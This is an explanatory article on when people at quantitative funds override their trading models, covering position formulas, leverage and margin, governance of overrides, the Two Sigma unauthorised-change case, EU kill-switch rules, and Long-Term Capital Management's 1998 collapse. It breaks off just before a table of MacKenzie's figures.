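# Human overrides of systematic trading models in market crises

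## How a systematic fund trades and where people can step in

A systematic fund, or quant fund, is an investment fund that normally uses computer models to set its positions, following rules that people fixed in advance. In a discretionary fund, people normally choose the positions, with or without help from models. Harvey, Rattray and colleagues compared hedge funds of both kinds in *Man vs. Machine* and described systematic managers as using rules that a computer carries out "with little or no daily human intervention". The managers of a systematic fund can still cut its positions, change its models or switch them off. Doing so may be an override, which is a decision by a person at the fund that its rules do not call for and that makes its positions differ from what the model prescribes.

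Quant managers tend to disapprove of overrides in principle. BNP Paribas Asset Management's *Quant investing in 2026* advises investors to trust a thoroughly tested model and avoid "emotional intervention during periods of market stress". Three earlier crises raise doubts about that advice. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that traded mainly bonds with borrowed money, collapsed in 1998 after Russia defaulted on its debt. In August 2007, many quantitative equity funds suffered extreme losses within three days, although the wider market at first moved little. In March 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic caused a market shock with few parallels in the data used to build the models.

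Much of the evidence on overrides is indirect or comes from managers' retrospective accounts. For example, *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) uses a simulated trading strategy because the funds and their brokers were not free to disclose what they had done.

### One trading day

A systematic fund might trade a thousand or so American shares once a day. Before the market opens, its computers collect share prices, trading volumes, company accounts and perhaps satellite images or social media posts. A forecasting model uses this data to estimate each share's expected return, which traders call a signal or alpha. A risk model estimates how much each share's price varies and how closely the shares move together. A cost model estimates the cost of trading. Part of that cost is the bid-ask spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer will pay and the lowest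 a seller will accept. If those prices are $99 and $101, anyone who sells at once receives $1 less per share than the midpoint of $100.

An optimiser, a program that searches for the best portfolio under given conditions, then combines the three estimates. *Simple Portfolios that Deliver Consistent Decent Returns* (Edén Wallberg and Karolin, 2026) summarises its task as maximising return minus risk minus cost, subject to limits on trading. *Multi-Period Trading via Convex Optimization* (Boyd, Busseti and colleagues, 2017) reports that the calculation takes under half a second for 1,500 shares on a single processor core. The difference between the new portfolio and the fund's current holdings becomes a list of orders, which execution software feeds into the market.

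The results also feed back into the earlier steps. *From Deep Learning to LLMs* (2025), a survey of AI in investment, describes a pipeline in which a monitoring module measures, for example, the portfolio's exposure to each industry and corrects an imbalance by adding a constraint to the optimiser. So a good deal of the intervention in the model's output is automatic.

A systematic fund doesn't need accurate forecasts of any one share. Boyd and colleagues built artificial forecasts with roughly the accuracy they would expect of a proprietary model, and these predicted the direction of a share's daily move correctly about 54% of the time. A fund makes money from such a small edge by placing many bets, and often by borrowing to make them larger.

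### A position as a formula

The fund's position in any share *i* is the product of two numbers:

hᵢ = G × wᵢ

Here hᵢ is the position in dollars, positive if the fund owns the share (a long position) and negative if it has bet against it (a short position). G is gross exposure, the value of all long positions plus the value of all short positions. The weight wᵢ is the share's portion of that total, with a plus or minus sign, so that the weights add up to one if the signs are ignored. It depends on the forecast, the risk and the trading cost. (Boyd and colleagues divide by the fund's capital instead of its gross exposure, which changes the scale of the weights and nothing else.)

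Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy is about the simplest rule that fits the formula. It buys shares that did worse than average yesterday and bets against those that did better, sizing each position in proportion to the share's distance from the average. If three shares returned +3%, 0% and −3%, the average is zero and the weights are −½, 0 and +½. The strategy is a simple form of statistical arbitrage, in which funds trade many securities over short periods, expecting unusual price differences to reverse.

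An optimiser brings in risk as well. For a single share, leaving trading costs aside, it looks for the position *x*, as a fraction of the fund's capital, that maximises

r̂x − γσ²x²

where r̂ is the forecast return, σ² the variance of the return (the square of its volatility) and γ a number that expresses how much the fund dislikes risk. The answer is x = r̂/(2γσ²). Doubling the forecast doubles the position, and doubling the variance halves it. Trading costs add inertia: if moving to the ideal position would gain less than the trade costs, the best trade is none.

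If the volatility of every share doubles while forecasts and correlations stay the same, variance quadruples and the ideal positions shrink to a quarter of their size. The model can therefore sell heavily in a crisis without human intervention. People also choose γ. Doubling it halves G and, without costs or binding limits, leaves every weight unchanged. Boyd and colleagues call such settings "knobs", which people adjust until the strategy performs well in tests on past data.

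### Leverage, margin and market neutrality

Suppose the fund has $100 million of its own capital and holds $400 million of shares long and $400 million short. To sell short, it borrows shares for a fee, sells them, and must later buy them back to return them. It profits if the price has fallen. The lender is typically its prime broker, a bank or securities firm that supplies hedge funds with cash and shares and holds their assets as collateral. The capital the fund must keep against its positions is called margin, and a margin call is the broker's demand for more.

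Gross exposure is $800 million, and leverage, which is gross exposure divided by capital, is 8:1. Khandani and Lo use the same measure and ratio in their example, where $25 million of capital supports $100 million each of long and short positions. They note that this is possible only under certain conditions, since the standard American margin rule, Regulation T, would require $100 million of capital for those positions, or leverage of 2:1.

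The fund is market-neutral because it holds equal amounts long and short. If all shares rise by 1%, it gains $4 million on its longs and loses $4 million on its shorts. The danger is that its longs do worse than its shorts. If the longs fall 1% and the shorts rise 1%, the fund loses $4 million on each side, for a total of 8% of its capital.

The loss also raises leverage before anyone trades. The longs are now worth $396 million and the shorts $404 million, so gross exposure is still $800 million, but capital has dropped to $92 million and leverage is about 8.7:1. Getting back to 8:1 takes $64 million of trades. Cutting gross exposure by a quarter takes $200 million of trades, roughly half of them sales of longs and half purchases to close shorts.

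The fund can afford this on a calm day. Boyd and colleagues assume that half the bid-ask spread is 0.05% of trade value, so the spread costs $100,000 on the $200 million. The fund's own effect on prices adds to this, and in their formula doubling the order multiplies that added cost by about 2.8. The formula leaves out the effect of other funds selling the same shares at the same time, which was the problem in August 2007.

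### Where a person can act

People can step in at several points, starting with the data. Suppose a company splits each share into two, the price drops from $100 to $50, and the data supplier misses the split. A rule that buys yesterday's losers would treat this as a 50% loss and give the share about 25 times the weight of one that fell 2% in a flat market. Somebody has to correct the price, but this is hardly an override, since it restores what the model would have prescribed with correct data. Discarding a true price because it looks too extreme is more like an override.

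A person can also exclude a security, which sets its weight to zero and leaves the optimiser to spread the exposure over the rest. The reason to do so is that news can arrive before it shows up in the data. In Institutional Investor's *Did the Model Do Anything Stupid*, Michael Hunstad, head of quantitative investing at Northern Trust Asset Management, gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the grounding that followed. He also credited portfolio managers with a third of the excess return of one of the firm's small-company strategies. That figure is the firm's estimate of its own staff's contribution, and it concerns everyday selection more than crises.

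Reweighting a signal happens earlier in the process. Most funds blend several forecasts, and a manager who distrusts one of them, such as the forecast that recent winners will keep winning, can reduce its share in the blend. Hundreds of position weights may change even if G stays the same, so an adjustment that looks small can produce many orders.

Cutting gross exposure is the bluntest change to the formula because it shrinks every position together. The manager can order a sale across the board or lower the leverage limit and let the optimiser select the trades. Boyd and colleagues favour lowering the limit in planned steps over several days, which will probably cost less than improvised selling and lets the fund keep using its forecasts in the meantime. This approach is only possible if the fund has several days to reduce its exposure.

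Trading by hand bypasses the formula and changes hᵢ directly. But the optimiser starts each run from the fund's current holdings, so if a manager sells a share that still scores highly in the model, the next run may buy it back. To prevent that, someone must also exclude the share or change a limit.

Finally, people can stop the system. In 2017, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, issued guidance that covers this case for robo-advisers, firms that manage savers' accounts by algorithm. According to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *SEC Weighs In on Robo Advisers Disclosure Suitability and Compliance Obligations*, such firms should disclose when they might override the algorithm, for example by halting trading in stressed markets. Halting trading does not remove risk, because the old positions remain and their weights change as prices move.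 Edén Wallberg and Karolin give the example of a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds, bought in 2005 and never adjusted, which was 86% shares by the end of 2025. In a fund with 8:1 leverage, one bad day is enough to change the risk noticeably.

### What an override is not

Three other events produce much the same trades as an override, and accounts of crises often run them together.

A risk rule is an instruction written in advance that cuts positions automatically when losses or volatility pass a limit. Volatility-control funds, which hold less when markets swing more, are built around such rules. Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*, drawing on a Bloomberg report, put their sales at about $400 billion of equities between mid-October and late November 2026. Such selling is the system working as designed, whereas a manager's decision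 to suspend it would have been an override.

A routine model revision changes what the model prescribes from then on, after research and testing. An override departs from the model's output without changing the model. In practice the two are easy to confuse, because so many revisions follow losses. *Did the Manager Change the Model or Just the Settings?* (CFA Institute, 2026) reports that in dozens of letters explaining losses to investors, the improvements systematic managers announced were almost always changes of settings, such as a shorter span of past data or a tighter risk target. A tighter risk target lowers G. If a manager imposes one in the middle of a rout, without the usual tests, the trades are the same as if the manager had ordered a cut, so it seems fairer to call it an override, however the manager describes it to investors.

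In a forced liquidation, lenders, brokers or withdrawing investors compel the fund to reduce its positions. Suppose the prime broker allows leverage of at most 8:1. After the bad day described above, the fund must either raise $8 million of new capital or close $64 million of positions. It can't choose the amount, but it may be able to choose which positions to close. If the optimiser picks them under the new limit, there is no override. If a manager picks them against the model's ranking, that choice is an override, even though the size of the sale was forced.

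These cases are very hard to tell apart from outside. Khandani and Lo thought that most of the funds hit in August 2007 had probably cut their positions, but could not say how many did so voluntarily and how many because they had broken their brokers' limits. The press had little more evidence. Bennett's *Are ‘quant funds’ to blame for volatility?* passed on rumours that quant funds were selling to meet margin calls. More recently, Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses* described widespread risk-cutting across stock-picking and systematic strategies in autumn 2026. Three weeks later, Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund leverage hits five-year low amid AI selloff* reported the outcome, citing Goldman Sachs. Since losses alone push leverage up, the funds must have reduced positions or raised capital. But the totals don't show how much of the selling was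 due to a rule, a lender's demand or a manager's change of mind.

Under this definition, whether a risk committee's decision counts as an override depends on what the rulebook requires. Suppose a fund loses 5%, which sends an automatic warning to the committee, and the committee cuts gross exposure by a quarter. If the rulebook requires a cut of a quarter after a 5% loss, the cut is a risk rule, even though people gave the order. If the rulebook requires only the warning and the committee was free to do nothing, the cut is an override, because the automatic process ended with the warning. A cut can also be partly each. If the rulebook requires a cut of at least a tenth and the committee's cut of a quarter comes to $200 million in trades, $80 million falls under the rule and the other $120 million is an override.

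## Who may overrule the model

In a systematic fund, the founder, the investment committee, the risk committee, the head of risk and the portfolio manager may all have some power to intervene, for example by ordering a cut in positions. They have different reasons for using that power. Few firms publish the rules that divide it, so any general account must be partly inferred from how firms are owned, how they pay people and what regulators require.

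### From the founder to the trading desk

A founder who controls the firm usually has the last word, because he or she can replace everyone else. According to AQR Capital Management's *Part 2A of Form ADV* (2025), a brochure it files with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, co-founder Clifford Asness is the firm's principal owner, and its outside minority shareholder has no role in the daily business. An owner in that position could probably overrule any committee, whatever its formal powers. Senior colleagues may still object, as some did in August 2007 when Renaissance Technologies founder Jim Simons wanted to cut positions.

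Founders can also share control and disagree with each other. Caproasia's *Two Sigma Investments David Siegel* reports that both co-founders of the quantitative manager Two Sigma sat on its management committee, and that the firm disclosed their disagreements over leadership, structure and succession as a material risk. Those disputes weren't about particular trades, but a committee that can't agree on who should run the firm might also be slow to agree to cut risk in a crisis.

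An investment committee typically approves new strategies, changes to models and the division of capital among strategies. It is well suited to deciding whether to reweight a signal, but if it meets once a week it can't do much about a loss that builds up in an afternoon. The portfolio manager runs the model from day to day and can respond sooner. He or she can typically correct data or exclude a security without anyone else's approval, but larger changes require it.

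The head of risk usually has a narrower power, to block trades or order reductions but not to open positions. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) sets technical standards for algorithmic trading under the EU securities law MiFID II. It requires firms to give risk and compliance staff "sufficient authority to challenge" the people responsible for the algorithms, but only when the trading disrupts the market or raises suspicions of market abuse. A head of risk who simply thinks the fund is about to lose too much money has to rely on whatever powers the firm has granted.

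Multi-manager firms divide their capital among many teams with separate strategies, and a central office can also intervene by shrinking a team's allocation or closing the team. Suppose the office allows a team $1 billion of gross exposure and halves that after a loss. The office needs no opinion on any individual share and may not doubt the team's model, since losses elsewhere in the firm can be reason enough to reduce risk everywhere. The cut is an override unless a written loss limit required it, although the team may experience it much like a forced liquidation.

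Sponsors of funds that invest clients' money with outside trading firms have a similar power. Merrill Lynch told investors in one such fund's 2012 annual report that the sponsor could change the underlying funds at its discretion. The investor's positions would therefore depend on a person's judgement even if every underlying fund followed its model perfectly.

### Why they disagree

The fund in the earlier example lost $8 million in a day and still has $800 million of gross exposure. Cutting every position by a quarter would shrink the next day's gain or loss by a quarter, before trading costs. The fund would regain $6 million instead of $8 million if its positions recovered by as much as they fell, and it would save $2 million if the loss repeated.

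The head of risk and the model's author weigh an override differently. Firms tend to judge a head of risk on losses avoided, so $2 million saved by an override matters more to that person than $2 million in gains forgone. They judge the model's author on returns, and the author may also reasonably believe that the trades have become more attractive because prices have moved further out of line. Both can be sincere and still recommend what suits their own records.

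Performance fees reinforce the author's incentives. AQR Capital Management charges some of its funds up to 36% of net profits, typically under high-water marks or similar terms that require a manager to make up earlier losses first. After an 8% loss, a fund has to gain about 8.7% to get back to its peak. Cutting exposure slows that recovery, while further losses can't reduce the current year's performance fee, which is already zero. But the firm also charges fees on assets, which it keeps only while clients stay, so an owner who thinks mainly about the firm's survival may side with the head of risk.

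### What managers promise their investors

The word "discretionary" can mislead here. In its legal sense, it means that the adviser can trade without asking the client first, whether or not a person may depart from the model. AQR Capital Management, for example, describes its process as systematic, but also describes all of the approximately $114 billion it managed at the end of 2024 as managed on a discretionary basis.

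The firm reserves the right to "add, remove, modify, overweight or underweight any of the strategies or factors" it uses at any time. Clients have no right to be told of a change to the models or to refuse it. The firm also warns that because its methods are proprietary, clients cannot determine "whether they are being followed". It may introduce changes gradually across accounts, so two clients with the same strategy could temporarily hold positions based on different versions of it. Much of this freedom is for ordinary research, but the same wording covers both a revision that follows months of testing and someone's decision to cut a factor in the middle of a rout.

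A partnership that trades cryptocurrency futures expects more than 45 models to generate most of its trades, according to a programme description on Autumn Gold, a database of trading firms. The general partner may also make discretionary trades "to a lesser extent", either to manage risk or to earn a return. Being allowed to trade for a return lets the general partner act on its own opinion even when there is no emergency and nothing is wrong with the models.

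Campbell & Company, a futures manager, comes closer to promising that it will follow its models. In a fund's annual report for 2021, it states that it makes "all trading decisions" and uses a systematic approach in which models generate signals for execution, but this doesn't bind it to execute every signal. Some futures funds use firmer wording, stating that the vast majority of trading decisions follow the computer's instructions without discretion. But a fund that followed its model on 247 of the year's 250 trading days could fairly claim to have met that standard, even if the three exceptions fell in the worst week of a crisis. None of this wording shows how often managers use the rights they reserve.

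An investor might well want something stricter. Someone who chose a fund for its tested record relied on tests of its rules, which give little evidence of what the manager would do after abandoning them. The investor may also own discretionary funds and want a holding that a manager's fear won't affect in the same way. A promise to follow the rules would also make it easier to tell bad luck from bad judgement when the fund loses money.

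Managers have good reasons not to promise that they will never override a model. AQR Capital Management warns that its strategies are unlikely to succeed unless their assumptions stay realistic or the firm adjusts them. A strict promise could therefore force a manager to keep trading on a model that everyone at the firm knew was wrong. Sometimes the promise would be impossible to keep, for example when exchanges suspend trading or governments restrict short selling. It would have to define the system precisely enough for someone to check compliance, and AQR fears that detailed disclosure would let competitors reverse-engineer its strategies. A manager who broke the promise to save the fund could also be sued.

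A promise to report every override afterwards would avoid most of these problems, because the reports would reveal the intervention but not the formula. Large investors may be able to negotiate something similar. AQR Capital Management grants some of them additional information, and even veto rights, in private side letters, though its brochure does not specify what they can veto.

### Changes without authority at Two Sigma

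All these reservations concern the firm's own decisions. In January 2025, however, the SEC took action against Two Sigma in a case where an employee had changed models without the firm's approval.

According to the SEC's order, Two Sigma staff had recognised by March 2019 that employees could alter models already in use, but the firm didn't deal with the weakness until August 2023. From November 2021, one researcher changed the settings of more than a dozen live models without authority, which led the firm to make investments for its clients that it would not otherwise have made. The changes went unnoticed for up to 21 months.

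Some funds and accounts earned over $400 million more than they would have with the approved settings, and others earned about $165 million less. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and, Caproasia reports, agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. The penalties also covered a separate violation, in which the firm required departing employees to state that they had filed no complaint with a government agency.

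The SEC faulted Two Sigma for failing to fix a known weakness and for failing to supervise the researcher. Both would have been failures even if every client had profited. The clients' combined net gain of more than $200 million was no defence, because some clients lost money and the firm owed a duty to each of them.

The case has features of both a revision and an override. The researcher changed the models themselves, as in a revision, but skipped the usual review. In substance it is closer to an override, because one person's unauthorised decision made the fund's positions differ from those the approved models would have produced. The case was unrelated to any market crisis, but it suggests that someone who can quietly change a setting may have more practical power over a fund than a risk chief who needs a committee's consent.

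To address this danger, the European Commission requires firms to record when they made a material change to trading software, what it was, who made it and who approved it. A person designated by senior management must review such a change beforehand. Firms could get around these rules by making many small changes, none of them material. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's securities regulator, warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

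### Stopping the orders and closing the positions

The same EU standards require a "kill functionality", an emergency measure that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it is connected to. Unless compliance staff have direct access to this function, they must always be able to reach the people who control it. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a firm doesn't need one button for all its systems, but a single decision must be enough to withdraw all its orders or any subset of them.

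These duties fall on investment firms and on direct members of trading venues, so many hedge funds meet them only indirectly. If a fund sends orders through a broker's electronic connection, the broker must ensure that the fund complies. If a firm uses an outside supplier's algorithm, ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

Cancelling orders leaves existing positions open. Suppose the fund from the earlier example, before its loss, sends out $200 million of orders to cut its $400 million of longs and $400 million of shorts by a quarter. By the time someone uses the kill function, the fund has sold $50 million of its longs but bought back only $10 million of its shorts. The kill function cancels the other $140 million of orders, leaving the fund $350 million long and $390 million short, so its gross exposure is still $740 million. The fund is also no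 longer market-neutral and would lose $2 million, or 2% of its capital, if all shares then rose by 5%. To close its remaining positions, it would have to send another $740 million of orders, possibly through the system it has just stopped.

Trading venues have their own kill function. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* allows them to cancel a member's unexecuted orders, for example if the member is technically unable to do so. Under a separate power, they can cancel completed transactions when their own systems malfunction. A fund that regrets a trade has to reverse it in the market at whatever price it can get.

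Other controls can hinder an emergency sale. Firms must set "hard blocks", which stop any order above a fixed size or outside a price range. ESMA advises that traders should not be able to lift a block on their own or avoid it by splitting the order. It also advises that risk and compliance staff should take part in any change to the limits. A portfolio manager may therefore need the agreement of those staff, even if the founder has approved the sale.

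Britain kept the EU's technical standards after leaving the union, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has checked how firms apply them. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, so its results may not carry over to hedge funds. Most had formal procedures for deploying algorithms, and some required a senior manager to approve every change. But some firms' lists of algorithms didn't name the people allowed to operate them, and others hadn't clearly defined who was responsible for the controls on orders. The FCA published no finding on how well the kill functions worked. It disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, that it had used attestations, which are formal confirmations from a firm, to make sure that two of the ten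 made progress.

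## LTCM in 1998 and positions too large to cut

The partners of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) used models to find price differences and estimate risks, but they decided themselves what to buy and how much. LTCM was therefore not a systematic fund, and it had no automatic system to override. Its collapse is still relevant to what overrides can achieve, because by late August 1998 the partners had full authority to cut the fund's positions and agreed that they had to, but couldn't.

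### How the partners used their models

John Meriwether founded LTCM, which began trading in February 1994, after leading a highly profitable group of bond traders at the investment bank Salomon Brothers. His partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for their work on pricing options. MacKenzie (2006), in *Arbitrage*, drew on interviews with several partners and concluded that they treated models as "a guide to strategy rather than a determinant of it". Meriwether, for example, wanted to know why a price difference existed before he traded on it. The reason might be a regulation that made insurance companies hold bonds of a particular maturity.

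Partners in a failed fund have an obvious motive to deny that they trusted their models blindly. MacKenzie also interviewed traders at other firms, which he says in another version of the chapter allowed him to check the insiders' accounts for bias. Some of the trades also support his view. LTCM bet that the share prices of Royal Dutch and Shell, both claims on the income of the same oil group, would move closer together. Traders had known about the price gap for years and did not need a sophisticated model to see it.

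The partners also used their own judgment to adjust their risk model. One of its inputs was the swap spread, the gap between the fixed interest rate on a swap (a contract to exchange two streams of interest payments) and the yield of a similar government bond. The dollar swap spread had typically varied by about 12 basis points (0.12 of a percentage point) a year, but the partners assumed 15. The correlations between their trades had been 0.1 or lower, but they used about 0.3 in their analyses.

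The second adjustment mattered more. If a fund holds ten equal trades, each of which typically gains or loses $100 million a year, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the typical annual swing of the whole portfolio in millions of dollars is

100 × √(10 + 90ρ)

At a correlation of 0.1 this comes to $436 million, and at 0.3 to $608 million, so the safety margin raised the estimated risk by about 40%. One partner, Richard Leahy, told MacKenzie that correlations reached about 0.7 in the crisis, which would raise the estimate by another 40%, to $854 million.

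The partners relied on stress tests for extreme events, calculating what a stock market crash, an Italian default or the failure of European monetary union would cost them. They bought what was in effect insurance against an Italian default and set money aside in case lenders suddenly demanded more collateral. Until 1998 this approach looked cautious, since the fund's value fluctuated by 11% a year, less than the 14.5% implied by the risk model.

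LTCM's managers had the most room for judgment in deciding how large the positions should be. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the main American financial authorities, found in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) that only the managers themselves limited the fund's size and borrowing. In Reeder's podcast interview *Inside Long Term Capital*, Eric Rosenfeld, a partner, recalled that when a trade lost money they looked for a lasting cause, such as a tax change. They closed the trade if they found one and might add to it if they didn't.

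As competitors crowded into bonds, the partners moved into areas where they had less of an advantage. They bought shares in companies that were about to be taken over and sold short the companies buying them, betting that the deals would go through. They also made simple bets on currencies. These trades relied relatively little on theory. Siconolfi, Raghavan and Pacelle (1998), in *How Salesmanship and Brainpower Failed to Save Long-Term Capital*, reported that Scholes, one of the fund's most famous theorists, challenged such trades at the weekly risk meetings, asking, "What if you had to get out?" His fellow theorist Merton and David Mullins, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, shared some of his concerns.

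### A convergence trade in small numbers

Most of LTCM's trades were bets that two related prices would converge. For example, investors might pay $101 for a newly issued American government bond, because it is easier to resell, and $100 for one issued six months earlier that will make almost identical payments. The newer bond should lose its premium as it ages.

The fund buys the older bond for $100 and pledges it as collateral for a loan, an arrangement called a repo. The lender advances only $98 in case the bond loses value, and the fund pays the remaining $2, called the haircut, from its own capital. It sets aside another $2 against losses, so the trade ties up $4. The fund then borrows the newer bond, sells it short for $101 and leaves the proceeds with the bond's owner as security.

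If interest rates rise and both bonds fall by $5, the fund loses $5 on one and gains $5 on the other. If the two prices converge, it earns the $1 difference, a 25% return on its $4 before financing costs. In 1994 LTCM bought $2 billion of 29½-year Treasury bonds and sold short $2 billion of 30-year ones. Siconolfi and colleagues reported that it made $25 million in six months on $12 million of capital.

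But the gap may widen to $3 before it closes. The fund has then lost $2, half the capital behind the trade, and has to hand over collateral to cover the loss. Yet the trade now looks better, because anyone who enters it can expect to earn $3. If the fund cuts its position instead, it must sell the older bond and buy back the newer one, which widens the gap further.

A fund that can hold both bonds until they mature will eventually get its money, but other convergence trades had no such end date. Royal Dutch shares cost about 8% more than they should have relative to Shell's in 1997 and at times over 17% more during the crisis, and the premium did not disappear until the spring of 2001. In *The Sociology of Arbitrage*, a reply to MacKenzie, Hardie argues that much of what traders call arbitrage is similar to most other investing. That seems right for this kind of trade, since a fund could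 be correct about the price and still run out of money before the premium disappeared.

### Less capital and the same positions

At the end of 1997 LTCM returned about $2.7 billion to its investors, which reduced its capital by 36% to $4.8 billion. According to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, LTCM apparently didn't shrink its positions to match. At the end of August 1998 it still had more than $125 billion of assets, over 25 times its capital at the start of the year. The ratio had been about 19 in August 1997, before the payout. Both leverage ratios use total assets instead of gross exposure.

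Derivatives added to the risk. The fund had futures with a face value of more than $500 billion and swaps of more than $750 billion. These sums are used to calculate payments and greatly overstate what the fund could lose. However, they indicate how many contracts others would have to close or replace if the fund failed.

Rosenfeld told Reeder that the partners saw fewer opportunities and expected returns of about 15% in 1998, after years of 40% or more. They considered investing only half of the fund's capital and waiting for better trades. They decided against this because they thought investors should choose how much to commit to this kind of trading, and could do so only if LTCM was always fully invested. The investors asked to put in more. Siconolfi and colleagues give a less flattering account, in which the partners worried about how their fees would look when opportunities were scarce,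 and increased their own stakes while reducing those of others.

LTCM lost about $400 million in May and June. On 7 July the owners of Salomon Brothers, which held many similar trades, announced they were closing its American arbitrage desk. By the end of the month LTCM's capital had fallen to $4.1 billion.

On 17 August Russia defaulted on its rouble debt, devalued its currency and stopped its banks from meeting some foreign obligations. LTCM had little money in Russia, but investors who had lost money there sold other assets, and other frightened investors moved into the safest and most easily traded securities. LTCM generally owned the less popular asset in each pair it traded and had shorted the more popular one, so it lost on many trades at once.

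LTCM lost $550 million on Friday 21 August 1998. A bet on a merger between two telecommunications companies had lost $150 million by 11 a.m., and trades tied to the American and British bond markets lost about $100 million each. Rosenfeld put the day's loss at 12% of the fund's capital, compared with about 1.5% on its previous worst day.

### Trying to get out

The partners flew home and met that Sunday. Those in Tokyo and London reported that trading there had almost stopped. Rosenfeld recalled that the partners agreed to raise new capital and sell large blocks of their positions, since small cuts would not be enough. That night they offered their entire portfolio of merger trades to the investor Warren Buffett, who agreed to consider it. They also hired J.P. Morgan to find buyers and investors.

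The fund lost another $1.8 billion in August and had $2.3 billion left at the end of the month. On 2 September Meriwether faxed investors, inviting them to invest more and describing the opportunities as "among the best that LTCM has ever seen". Merton recalled that the fax was on the internet within five minutes. Many readers evidently took it as a sign of desperation.

Goldman Sachs replaced J.P. Morgan in early September and had no more success raising money. Rosenfeld told Reeder that on a good day Goldman might line up $200 million or $300 million, and the fund would lose as much in the market. LTCM's partners also refused to take the money in small amounts. They wanted one sum large enough to make the fund safe, because they thought new investors should be betting on the trades and not on whether the fund would survive.

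Selling was hard because LTCM's positions were so big. In some futures markets it held well over a tenth of all outstanding contracts. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets noted that the fund had great difficulty reducing its risk even though it wasn't trying to sell everything at once. Rosenfeld thought a small fund could probably have got back within its risk limits.

High leverage made the problem worse. In the earlier trade, the fund has $100 of bonds on each side and $4 of capital, which is leverage of 25:1 if only one side counts. Suppose it closes a quarter of the trade, leaving $75 on each side. If its own trading widens the price gap by 50 cents, it loses 50 cents and leverage falls to about 21:1. If the gap widens by $1, capital drops to $3 and leverage stays at 25:1. If it widens by $2, capital drops to $2 and leverage rises to 37.5:1. A share fund like the one in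 the earlier example, with leverage of 4:1 on this measure, would have to move prices by more than 6% before cutting a quarter of its position failed to reduce its leverage.

Many of the natural buyers already held the same trades. Salomon's managers had closed the American desk against the advice of Costas Kaplanis, the firm's head of global arbitrage. Kaplanis told MacKenzie that they had another desk sell its positions, and that this desk sold faster because it was not accountable for the losses. A large British bank abandoned its bet on sterling swap spreads when senior managers grew uneasy about the daily swings. In both cases managers overruled their traders. Each decision may have made sense for the firm, but together they pushed prices further against everyone who still held the trades.

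Risk rules had the same effect. Many banks capped each trading desk's value at risk, a statistical estimate of how much it could lose, and a desk that reached its limit had to sell. According to an essay in the London Review of Books, these rules drove away the traders who would normally have bought when prices moved too far apart. Similar crowding occurred again in August 2007, among funds that traded shares.

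Other firms also had reason to trade against LTCM once they knew it was in trouble. *We were pushed, says flopped hedge fund* (Tran, 1999) reports Meriwether's claim that the few positions the market didn't know about recovered quickly. His partner Leahy complained about competitors, saying "all of a sudden they were liquidating our positions". Both men had lost their fortunes and had reason to blame others, but there is some independent evidence. MacKenzie cites an analysis of Chicago trading records in which market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell, seem to have bought bond futures a minute or two before LTCM's broker did. This was apparently legal, and it made LTCM's purchases more expensive.

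LTCM's trading partners could hurt the fund without trading, by putting high values on options it had sold them. These were long-term options on stock market indices, which would lose LTCM money if investors came to expect bigger swings. The fund had to hand over collateral whenever the options rose in value. Because the options rarely traded, a bank could choose from a wide range of plausible prices, and a high one brought in more collateral before the fund failed. One banker whom MacKenzie quotes admitted that this was the reason for choosing high values. Rosenfeld estimated that such valuations cost LTCM about $1 billion, almost half of its September losses. The fund's investors had agreed to leave their money in for at least three years, but it had no comparable protection against its lenders.

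### The rescue

By 21 September the fund was at risk of defaulting within two days. Its broker, Bear Stearns, had warned that it would cut off access to the fund's cash and positions after the 23rd. On the morning of the 23rd, Buffett, Goldman Sachs and the insurer AIG offered $250 million for the fund and planned to add $3.75 billion of capital. The offer expired in about an hour. The partners said they wanted to accept but couldn't in the form proposed, and nobody could reach Buffett, who was travelling in a remote area, to approve a change.

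That evening fourteen banks and securities firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted and encouraged the talks but supplied no money. The firms had a strong interest in agreeing because LTCM estimated that a default would cost its 17 largest trading partners between $3 billion and $5 billion. The original owners kept the other 10%, worth about $400 million. The new owners now had the power to decide what to sell, but the original owners stayed on to run the fund from day to day, with limited pay and, according to Federal Reserve History's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*, under a committee of the new owners.

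### What went wrong

LTCM's partners knew that history was an imperfect guide and corrected for it with safety margins and stress tests, though nowhere near enough. This counts against the popular explanation that they believed blindly in their models. The models still failed, since an annual volatility of 14.5% implies a typical monthly swing of about 4%, and LTCM lost 44% in August. A jump in correlations from 0.3 to 0.7 would raise the typical swing only to about 6%, so individual prices must also have moved far more than the model allowed for. *A $4.5bn hole in the hedge* (Dunbar, 1999) attributes the failure to the assumption that there would always be plenty of buyers and sellers, which LTCM's size made false.

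The President's Working Group on Financial Markets stressed leverage in explaining LTCM's crisis. MacKenzie finds this explanation almost true by definition, like blaming a plane crash on the plane having left the ground. He also notes that the five largest American investment banks had average leverage of 27:1 at the end of 1998, the same as LTCM's early that year. That comparison understates LTCM's risk, because a bank's trading desk can draw on the bank's other income and sources of cash. The Working Group also judged that LTCM's exposure to some market risks was probably several times that of the big dealers' trading portfolios. Leverage explains why LTCM couldn't wait out losses that a less indebted fund could have survived, but not why so many prices moved against it.

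MacKenzie's own explanation is imitation. Rivals had copied LTCM or found the same trades for themselves, and together they held what he calls a "superportfolio". When some of them sold, the others lost. To test this, he looked for cases where a general rush to safety and a sell-off of LTCM-like positions should have had different effects. A rush to safety should widen swap spreads everywhere. A sell-off should widen them mainly where LTCM had bet on their narrowing. His figures, in basis points, are averages for each period:

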